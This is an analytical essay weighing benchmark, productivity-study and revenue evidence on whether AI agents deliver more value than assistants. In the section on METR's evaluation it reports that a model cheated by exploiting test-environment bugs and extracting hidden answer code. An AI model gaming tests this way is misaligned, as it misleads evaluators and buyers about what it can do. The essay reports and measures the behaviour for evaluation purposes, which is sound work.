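*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looks. But most of the growth since the coding agents of 2025 came above 30 minutes, where longer tasks really are harder.

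### What counts as a success

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended less on statistics than on how it scored cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard agent loop. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

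| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually uses the first method, which is also the most sensible one for a buyer, who doesn't want a program that passes tests by copying the answers. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly more capable than the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

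METR released an expanded set of measurements in November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the best models had improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

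### Operating a computer

The original OSWorld evaluation in 2024 gave agents 369 tasks on a virtual computer and checked the machine's final state. The best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best agents were scoring above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. In September, *cua-speedrun* (2026) noted that several developers were reporting scores above the human level.

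These tasks are short. In June, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 harder tasks, which take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 for the earlier ones. Most require the agent to use information from one program or website in another, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The best configuration fully completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

With credit for partial completion, the same configuration scored 54.8%, which suggests that agents do much of the work before something goes wrong. They forgot constraints, missed information that appeared midway or didn't check the result. The partial score is a poor guide to their value, because a user who receives a half-finished expense claim has to find out which parts are correct, and this might take longer than filling it in herself.

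METR's 16-hour horizon comes mostly from software tasks, which may explain why it seems to conflict with a 20.6% success rate on tasks of about 1.6 hours. In other fields, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A company therefore can't infer from a coding agent's horizon that the same model will complete an afternoon of office work.

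### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a customer would pay for the result. It gave agents real freelance projects, many in fields such as design and video, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects. By then, GPT-5 already had a time horizon of about three hours on METR's software tasks.

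The launch scores show that the general-purpose agents companies were selling in late 2025 could complete very few freelance projects alone. The scores predate the 2026 models, so they don't show how much of this work agents could do a year later.

### Research at the AI companies

Drexler's development services would have to do AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post also reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention, so a success rate that includes those tasks measures what a researcher and an agent achieve together.

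OpenAI then published figures in November on how often agents completed its employees' real tasks unaided, rather than tasks designed as a benchmark. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The figure for Google is about 9 minutes. He also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

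The two accounts are compatible. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two ranges, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are little more than guesses because each month has only two points, and their agreement with Naam's is partly luck. But the pattern makes sense if agents became much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones.

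Naam says that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes, but that comparison uses an extrapolation from a general capability index. METR's chart gives Mythos Preview 4 hours, which is only 15 times as long as OpenAI's figure. Some of that gap arises because the two measures are based on different people's working times. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. He is right that an hour on a benchmark isn't equivalent to an hour of office work, but the improvement in both measures is still real.

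The hardest part of research to automate may be deciding what to try. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. With only two papers, and graders who had their own answers in mind, the study can't establish how often agents fail at research. It does distinguish engineering ability from the ability to make progress on a research question, which a single success rate would combine.

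METR found a similar limit by comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews and a model's estimates to calculate that people had spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% increase in speed, much of it on ideas that failed. Six models each started from a highly optimized record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the two best models increased the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements, at least on a problem where people had already found the easy ones.

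### Products that came before the capability

Several products launched well before agents could reliably do what their makers advertised. The table sets each launch beside the closest measurement.

| Product and launch | What it offered | Closest measurement | Had the capability arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, March 2024 | An AI software engineer | 13.86% of a SWE-bench sample | No |
| Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | General use of a computer | 14.9% on OSWorld | No |
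| Operator, January 2025 | Errands in a browser | 38.1% on OSWorld | Only in part |
| Manus, March 2025 | A general agent | 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, seven months later | No |
| Codex, May 2025 | Separate coding tasks | About 110 minutes at 50% for o3, the model family it used | Largely, with human review |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Office work | Over 85% on OSWorld-Verified, 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | For short tasks |

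The coding agents of 2025 best fit an explanation based on capability. When Codex launched, models could complete many tasks that took a person an hour or more, and users could review each change before accepting it. Computer-use products launched when they were less capable, though Anthropic called its version a beta and published its low score.

A company that expects the length of tasks agents can complete to double every few months has good reason to release a weak agent early, learn how people use it and replace the model later, so an early launch doesn't necessarily mean the company was following fashion. Computer-use agents improved enough within two years to justify this approach for short tasks. In 2025 they were not yet good enough for whole freelance projects, and a customer who bought one for that purpose would have been relying on future improvement.

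### Why higher scores don't decide the value claim

As models become able to do longer jobs, users have more reason to prefer agents to assistants. An agent makes about 318 tool calls on a typical OSWorld 2.0 task. If an assistant's user had to carry out each call by hand, at one minute per call, she would need 5.3 hours for a job she could do alone in 1.6 hours. Better answers from the assistant would not make this worthwhile unless they also reduced the number of steps. This part of the shift to agents therefore follows from a real gain in capability.

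The comparison with workflows is different because a better model also improves each step of a workflow. Suppose a workflow's success rate on some job rises from 20% to 70% in two years, while an agent's rises from 25% to 75%. The agent's score has tripled, but its advantage is still five percentage points. A chart of the agent's scores alone would look like strong evidence for agents, even though the buyer's choice between the agent and the workflow had barely changed.

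These benchmarks set bounded tasks, and even a thousand-hour METR task would be bounded. Like the comparisons of agents with workflows, they include no agent with open-ended goals, so they can't test the value claim directly.

The results on judgement are more relevant to the value claim. An open-ended agent has to choose its own tasks, but the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't make substantial progress even on a question people had chosen for them. A buyer in 2026 would probably gain little by letting such an agent set its own research direction. That is consistent with the value claim but doesn't test it, because Drexler was writing about far more capable agents.

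## Studies of agents and productivity

Benchmarks measure what an agent can do alone, but a buyer wants to know how much more her staff will produce with one. She could give them an assistant instead, so the most useful figure is how much more they produce with an agent than with an assistant. Most productivity studies compare AI with no AI, and only a few distinguish agents from assistants.

### Trials with experienced developers

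A randomized trial randomly assigns which people may use AI, or on which tasks, so that eager users and easy tasks don't all end up in one group. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024, before coding agents were common. AI features cut the time they spent on a complex assignment by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide.

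A METR trial the following year found the opposite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people to estimate their own speedup.

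The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with both a chat window and an agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could choose any AI tool or none, so the trial tested access to AI in early 2025 and can't separate the effect of agents from that of assistants. The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

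METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks while agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. With AI, the original developers now took 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

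Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the rest, so the whole list takes 25 hours instead of 40, a saving of 37.5%. If she keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the remaining seven take 22 hours instead of 28, and the measured saving is only 21%.

METR had also cut its pay for the follow-up from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would reduce the problem of developers holding back tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users would then be even less likely to join. Trials are the best way to isolate cause, but this kind gets harder to run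 as the tools become more useful. The results also go out of date quickly, since newer models had replaced those in the first trial by the time the second began.

### Agents compared with assistants

Roll-out studies follow people or companies that adopt a tool during their ordinary work. They can be larger and more current than trials, but early adopters may differ from everyone else, or may adopt a tool just as they get busy. Researchers usually take the change in adopters' output and subtract the change among similar people who didn't adopt. This removes trends that affect both groups, but not a burst of work that coincides with adoption. Many of these studies count commits (saved sets of code changes) or pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project's main code).

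Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default mode. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a post on Cursor's own website, reports that the study covered tens of thousands of users. Organizations that already used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after the change, relative to organizations that didn't use it, though the post gives no confidence interval. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed didn't change significantly.

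This is close to a comparison of an agent with an assistant, since these organizations already had Cursor's earlier features. But the comparison group didn't use Cursor at all, so the 39% could include the effect of other product improvements, or faster growth at companies that adopt Cursor early. Some of the extra output may also have been routine. The trade publication LeadDev notes that the sample requests included adding documentation and tidying up large files.

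Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, 2026) found that coding agents brought much less benefit to teams that already had AI tools. They matched open-source projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in mid-2025, with similar projects that hadn't. In 401 projects with no sign of an AI code editor, commits rose by 36% (95% interval: 23% to 51%, calculated from the published standard error). In 117 projects that already used one, commits rose by only 3% (−14% to 23%). A measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second.

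If an AI code editor counts as an assistant, an agent seems to add little to it. However, Agarwal and colleagues identified earlier use from configuration files for products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which include their own agents, so some of the projects may already have been using agents. The 117 projects were also more popular, and the need for review may limit how fast they accept new code.

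*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of tools: autocomplete from 2022, agents from 2025 that a developer supervises in real time, and autonomous agents, also from 2025, that return a finished pull request. Many apparent non-adopters in 2025 might have been using AI privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors. The last column counts only the agent's own contributions.

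| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code changed | +228% (194 to 263) | +741% (704 to 779) | +658% (512 to 805) |
| Commits | +36% (30 to 42) | +109% (104 to 114) | +34% (29 to 38) |
| Pull requests | +11% (6 to 16) | +65% (61 to 70) | +72% (61 to 83) |
| Projects worked on | +14% (10 to 17) | +26% (24 to 27) | +14% (13 to 15) |
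| Releases | +10% (2 to 18) | +20% (15 to 25) | Not measured |

The headline result, a 180% rise in commits, is the sum of the three figures in that row. Demirer and colleagues add them because developers adopt newer tools alongside older ones, but the study didn't follow one group of people through all three generations of tools.

Supervised agents raised commits three times as much as autocomplete. Some of the difference probably comes from better models, since autocomplete in 2022 ran on a much weaker model. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The type of developer who adopts each tool may also matter. Commits rose by 199% with Claude Code but by only 43% with GitHub Copilot's supervised agent, not much more than the 36% for Copilot's autocomplete.

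Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI, to check whether people adopt tools when they are busy. Commits rose by about 23% in the long run. A bias of that size would account for less than half of the agents' effect on commits, but it is larger than their entire effect on releases.

In a pilot at the classified-advertising company Adevinta, Claude Code also did better than Copilot, which brought almost negligible gains. This is weak evidence, because most of the engineers already had access to Copilot and may have had most of its benefits before the pilot began.

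### From writing code to releasing software

The gains in the table mostly shrink as code gets closer to its users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release.

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them writing code and 64 reviewing and testing it. With AI, developers write code 2.8 times as fast, a gain of 180%, but each release needs as much review and testing as before. The total is now

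36 / 2.8 + 64 ≈ 12.9 + 64 = 76.9 hours.

The team can now produce about 130 releases in the time that 100 used to take (100 × 100 / 76.9), a gain of 30%. If writing code took no time at all, the gain would be only about 56% (100 / 64 − 1). If AI instead kept its current coding speedup and also doubled the speed of review and testing, a release would take 44.9 hours and output would rise by 123%.

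The example uses a 36-hour share because it reproduces the study's combined 30% gain in releases, so the match isn't evidence of how developers spend their time. The example also treats a rise in commits as a rise in speed.

Demirer and colleagues use a more general model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when its input of code rises by 1%. At this elasticity, even an unlimited supply of code can raise the stage's output to only (1 − θ)^(−1/3) times its old level. If θ is 0.5, output can rise by at most 26%.

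New releases may also go unused. Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces and found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take longer to discover them. Releases are also an imperfect measure because the estimates include only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample, and the data omits software that companies build for internal use.

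Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer suggests companies move resources to the later stages of software development, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Companies could also automate those stages.

### A company that automated its reviews

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company with 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were each writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. Merged pull requests per engineer had risen to 2.31 times their earlier level.

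AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 usage levels, multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

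He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use the tools more. That is plausible, but developers chose how heavily to use AI, and productive developers may have used it more. The company also switched from Cursor to Claude Code during the study while the models were improving, so the results don't isolate the effect of agents.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. These changes let the company avoid the limit in the 100-hour example, which assumes that each release still gets as much review as before.

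The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no obvious collapse in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't measure problems that build up slowly, such as the extra complexity that Agarwal and colleagues found. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Human review is also less common for some AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024,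 before agentic tools were in use, and later fell below 30%.

Approving a routine code change is a tactical decision by Drexler's criteria, so these falling review rates don't contradict the authority claim, but they show people giving up a check they used to perform.

### Studies outside software

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, use Perplexity's own product data to compare the company's agent, Computer, with its search assistant, Search. They matched sessions that began with nearly the same request. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues estimate that the matched tasks took 36 minutes with Computer and would take a person with Search 269 minutes, a saving of 87%.

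This advantage is much larger than the software studies suggest, and it probably overstates the time users saved. Someone who types a request into a search product may want only a quick answer and not intend to spend four more hours on the task. People also chose which product to use, so identical requests may have had different purposes.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 2,234 participants to work with either people or AI agents on ads for a think tank. Teams that included AI produced 50% more ads per worker than all-human teams, with better text but worse images. An agent can therefore be a productive partner, but the experiment did not compare agents with ordinary assistants.

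### How large the advantage is

A better experiment would randomly assign employees to use the same model as either an assistant or an agent, and measure how much useful work they finished. Without one, the roll-out studies are the best evidence on agents and assistants, although they are confounded.

Agents probably help developers produce more code than assistants do. Sarkar's study and the GitHub data both support this, and the contrary result from Agarwal and colleagues has a wide interval and a doubtful comparison group. The advantage in finished software is smaller. If developers already had autocomplete when they adopted a supervised agent, the agent added about 20% to their releases. If many had no assistant before, the fairer estimate is the 10-point difference between the two columns, with an interval of roughly 1 to 20 points. Better models and busy adopters could account for much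 of either figure.

Such a gain is a reason to buy a bounded agent, but like the benchmark scores, it doesn't test the value claim. The bottleneck does give companies a motive to hand over more of the process to AI, which is consistent with Gwern's argument about slow human supervisors. The company that He and colleagues studied did this by adding automated reviewers, which are still bounded services.

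## Sales, adoption and continued use

If agents help people produce more than assistants do, buyers should be willing to pay more for them. Revenue by product would show where buyers spend their money. Retention, the share of people who still use a product months after trying it, would show whether they found it worth keeping. The most direct evidence would be a price premium per completed task, which is the extra amount a buyer pays to have an agent finish a job instead of doing it herself with an assistant, after counting the cost of her time.

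AI companies publish company-wide revenue more readily than any of these, but it is a poor substitute. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, uses the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing to divide this total into $13.06 billion from customers who pay by usage and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. Neither figure separates agents from assistants, because customers pay for usage whether the model is running an agent, a fixed workflow or a chat window, and one subscription can cover both chat and agents.

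### What developers pay for

Coding agents have the clearest product-level figures. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code's "run-rate revenue" had passed $2.5 billion. Companies typically calculate a run rate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026), so Claude Code was earning about $208 million a month. *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, by the private research firm Sacra, gives estimates from about the same time of $2 billion for Cursor and $1 billion for Codex. Adding the three figures would count some money twice, because Cursor pays to offer Anthropic's models.

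Anthropic's total run rate was $14 billion on the day of the announcement, so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of it. Some of the rest probably came from other companies' coding agents that run on Claude.

Revenue can also rise because agents use a lot of tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. An agent that takes four attempts to fix a bug may cost four times as much as one that succeeds immediately, for the same repair. Higher token use can't fully explain Claude Code's revenue growth in early 2026, because Anthropic reported that weekly users had doubled since January 1. It said revenue had more than doubled over the same period, without giving an exact figure, so spending per user may have risen too.

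Later price changes make revenue harder to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's claim that its newest model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic would then need about 67% more tasks to earn the same amount, so its revenue could fall even if customers gave agents more work.

Some spending may not reflect a preference. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant claims that an unnamed client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the mistake would have added $6 billion to Anthropic's annualized run rate for that month.

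The prospectus includes one comparison between people who use the coding agent and people who don't. In the third quarter of 2026, users of Anthropic's enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. According to 华尔街见闻, the top 5% of enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. These figures compare the average of one group with the heaviest users of the other. If the top 5% of Claude Code users spend 20 times the other group's average, they contribute 0.05 × 20 = 1 times that average to their own group's mean. Claude Code users must therefore average at least as much as the others, and almost certainly more, but the figures don't show how much more.

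One company's spending over time is better evidence. The software company that He and colleagues studied increased its Claude Code spending per developer about twentyfold in nine months. It had already used Cursor and could have chosen a cheaper product. However, it was trying to meet its output target, so it may have bought more than its developers would have chosen themselves.

### Retention and switching

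Anthropic reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, but this rate does not measure how many customers stay. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. For example, if ten companies each spent $10,000 last year, and five left while the other five now spend $180,000 each, the group's spending has risen from $100,000 to $900,000. The retention rate is 900%, even though half the customers have left.

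The rate excludes individual subscribers and covers everything Anthropic sells to the customers it includes. A few large accounts may also strongly influence it, since five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The rate does show that existing customers greatly increased their spending, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many could have reduced it at any time. But it doesn't show what share of companies kept an agent after trying one.

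Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed, from 147% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the year's first three quarters, with the last figure taken from media reports. The newsletter raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, saying that users had disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

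Use of OpenAI's agents was growing rapidly at the same time, which fits Zvi's explanation better. Some buyers were probably switching between agents, and there is little sign that they were going back to assistants. Buyers also move quickly to new models. Anthropic disclosed that over 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old (OnlyCFO, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026). This suggests that customers care about capability, although some had to switch because Anthropic retires old models.

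OpenAI publishes user counts more often than revenue by product. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when its desktop app launched in February. In July, OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and began counting the two products' users together. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the combined total of 10 million is OpenAI's own estimate, doesn't separate out paying users and gives little indication of how often people return.

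OpenAI also made its agents easier to reach that month by moving the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and resetting everyone's usage limits, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Within hours of one of OpenAI's announcements about user numbers, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limit by 50%. When sellers keep offering more work for the same money, user growth doesn't show that buyers would pay a premium.

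### The agent that lost its users

ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator, did much worse. It could build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* reports that the agent reached 4 million paying weekly users around its July 2025 launch, or about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, but had fewer than 1 million a few months later. These user figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

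These figures are the closest thing to published retention data for a general computer-use agent, but they don't track individual users. Some of the later users may have been new, which would mean that even fewer of the original 4 million had stayed. Other people may have used the agent only once a month and so been missing from most weekly counts. Cost probably didn't cause the fall, since the agent came with a subscription these people already had.

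The source said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some customers didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. OpenAI turned to narrower products such as Shopping Research, which recommends things to buy. This slightly supports Drexler's picture of differentiated services, at least in how the services are sold.

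ChatGPT, the chat assistant, has far more users than any of these products. According to the Chinese portal 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), OpenAI announced at its developer event in September 2026 that ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users and that Codex and ChatGPT Work together had over 35 million. The two agents had about 3% as many weekly users as ChatGPT.

| Product | Date | Figure | Who states it |
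|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2026 | Run rate over $2.5 billion | Anthropic, unaudited |
| Cursor | Early 2026 | Run rate of $2 billion | Sacra, an estimate |
| Codex | January 2026 | Run rate of $1 billion | Sacra, an estimate |
| Codex | June 2026 | Over 5 million weekly users | OpenAI, unaudited |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | 10 million weekly users | OpenAI, unaudited, in The Next Web |
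| Codex and ChatGPT Work | September 2026 | Over 35 million weekly users | OpenAI, unaudited, in 新浪网 |
| ChatGPT agent | Around July 2025 | 4 million paying weekly users | An unnamed source, in The Information |
| ChatGPT agent | A few months later | Under 1 million paying weekly users | The same source |
| ChatGPT | September 2026 | Over 1.2 billion weekly users | OpenAI, unaudited, in 新浪网 |

### Why coding agents sold better

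The difference between Claude Code and ChatGPT agent is probably due largely to the time it takes to check their work. Suppose a job takes *T* minutes by hand, checking the agent's result takes *c* minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the user redoes every failure by hand, the job takes her *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes on average. The agent saves her time only if *c* is less than *pT*.

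An unreliable agent can save time on a programming task while wasting it on an errand, as two hypothetical examples show. Suppose a bug takes an hour to fix by hand and ten minutes to review. If the agent succeeds half the time, the developer spends 10 minutes reviewing its work and an average of 30 minutes redoing failed fixes. The total is 40 minutes, which saves 20. Now suppose an online grocery order takes ten minutes by hand and five to check. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, close to Operator's score on OSWorld at launch, the shopper spends an average of 5 + 6 = 11 minutes, one more than without the agent. A success rate of 85% would bring this down to 6.5 minutes.

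Mistakes in code are also easier to undo. A developer can discard a bad patch before it reaches any customer. If the shopper checks only after the order has gone through, and fixing a wrong order takes 30 minutes, even the 85% agent takes up 6.5 + 0.15 × 30 = 11 minutes of her time on average. ChatGPT agent asks for approval before a purchase, which avoids most of the time spent fixing orders, but she has to stay available while it works.

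Coding agents can do most of their work in text, reading files and error messages directly instead of working from screenshots. Their users are also unusually skilled. Developers already write down their tasks as issues, know how to test the results and can often tell why an attempt failed. Someone who opens a general agent in a browser has to think of a suitable task and work out how far to trust the agent.

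These features occurred together, so we can't tell from the sales figures which mattered most. AI companies also worked hard to make models better at code, and employers often paid for the agents. But if the features of the work matter, agents should spread next to jobs whose results people can inspect before using them, even if those jobs don't involve code.

### Firms that adopt agents

Surveys of firms show that the use of agents is growing faster than profits from AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting that AI had any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed flat at 37%.

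Agents may have increased profits even though the share stayed flat. The share includes companies that reported any effect, so it wouldn't change if a small effect became a large one. A company that expanded its use of agents in June might also have nothing to report by August. But if many companies had earned their first visible profit from AI by scaling agents, the share should have risen. McKinsey's figures are better evidence that large companies expect agents to increase profits than that agents already do.

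The US Census Bureau's survey covers a broader range of businesses and asks about AI of any kind. The share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. McKinsey's higher figure covers only very large companies, so the two surveys don't conflict. But the Census series can't show whether firms were buying agents, because a company whose staff use a chatbot to edit letters could count the same as one that runs hundreds of agents.

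Large customers that build their own software on Claude seem increasingly willing to buy ready-made agents too. According to Anthropic's prospectus, more than half of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with the company use both its developer platform and its own applications, such as Claude Code or Cowork, up from about 30% at the end of 2025 (reported in IT之家, *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法*, 2026). The increase could reflect demand for agents, or just the ease of buying a second product from an existing supplier.

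Some other organizations have cut back because of the cost of usage, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, doubts that most customers are seeing gains to match the growth in their Claude bills. Neither source gives figures for these claims, but the measured gains in finished software were much smaller than the gains in code, which is consistent with OnlyCFO's doubt.

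### Preferences by kind of work

In software development, many buyers seem to prefer agents. Claude Code's revenue and user numbers grew together, its heaviest users cost their employers far more than a typical chat user, and developers had cheaper assistants available. We still don't know how much more buyers would pay per completed task for an agent than for an assistant, because nobody has published a comparison in which similar teams choose between the two at known prices.

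The evidence for reports, spreadsheets and presentations is promising but recent. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that people in office jobs made up about 20% of Codex's users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. They mainly used it to make documents. According to Anthropic's prospectus, adoption of Cowork also outpaced that of Claude Code at the same point after launch. These trends fit the explanation based on the features of the work, since a person can read a document before sending it, and a spreadsheet is easier to correct than a purchase.

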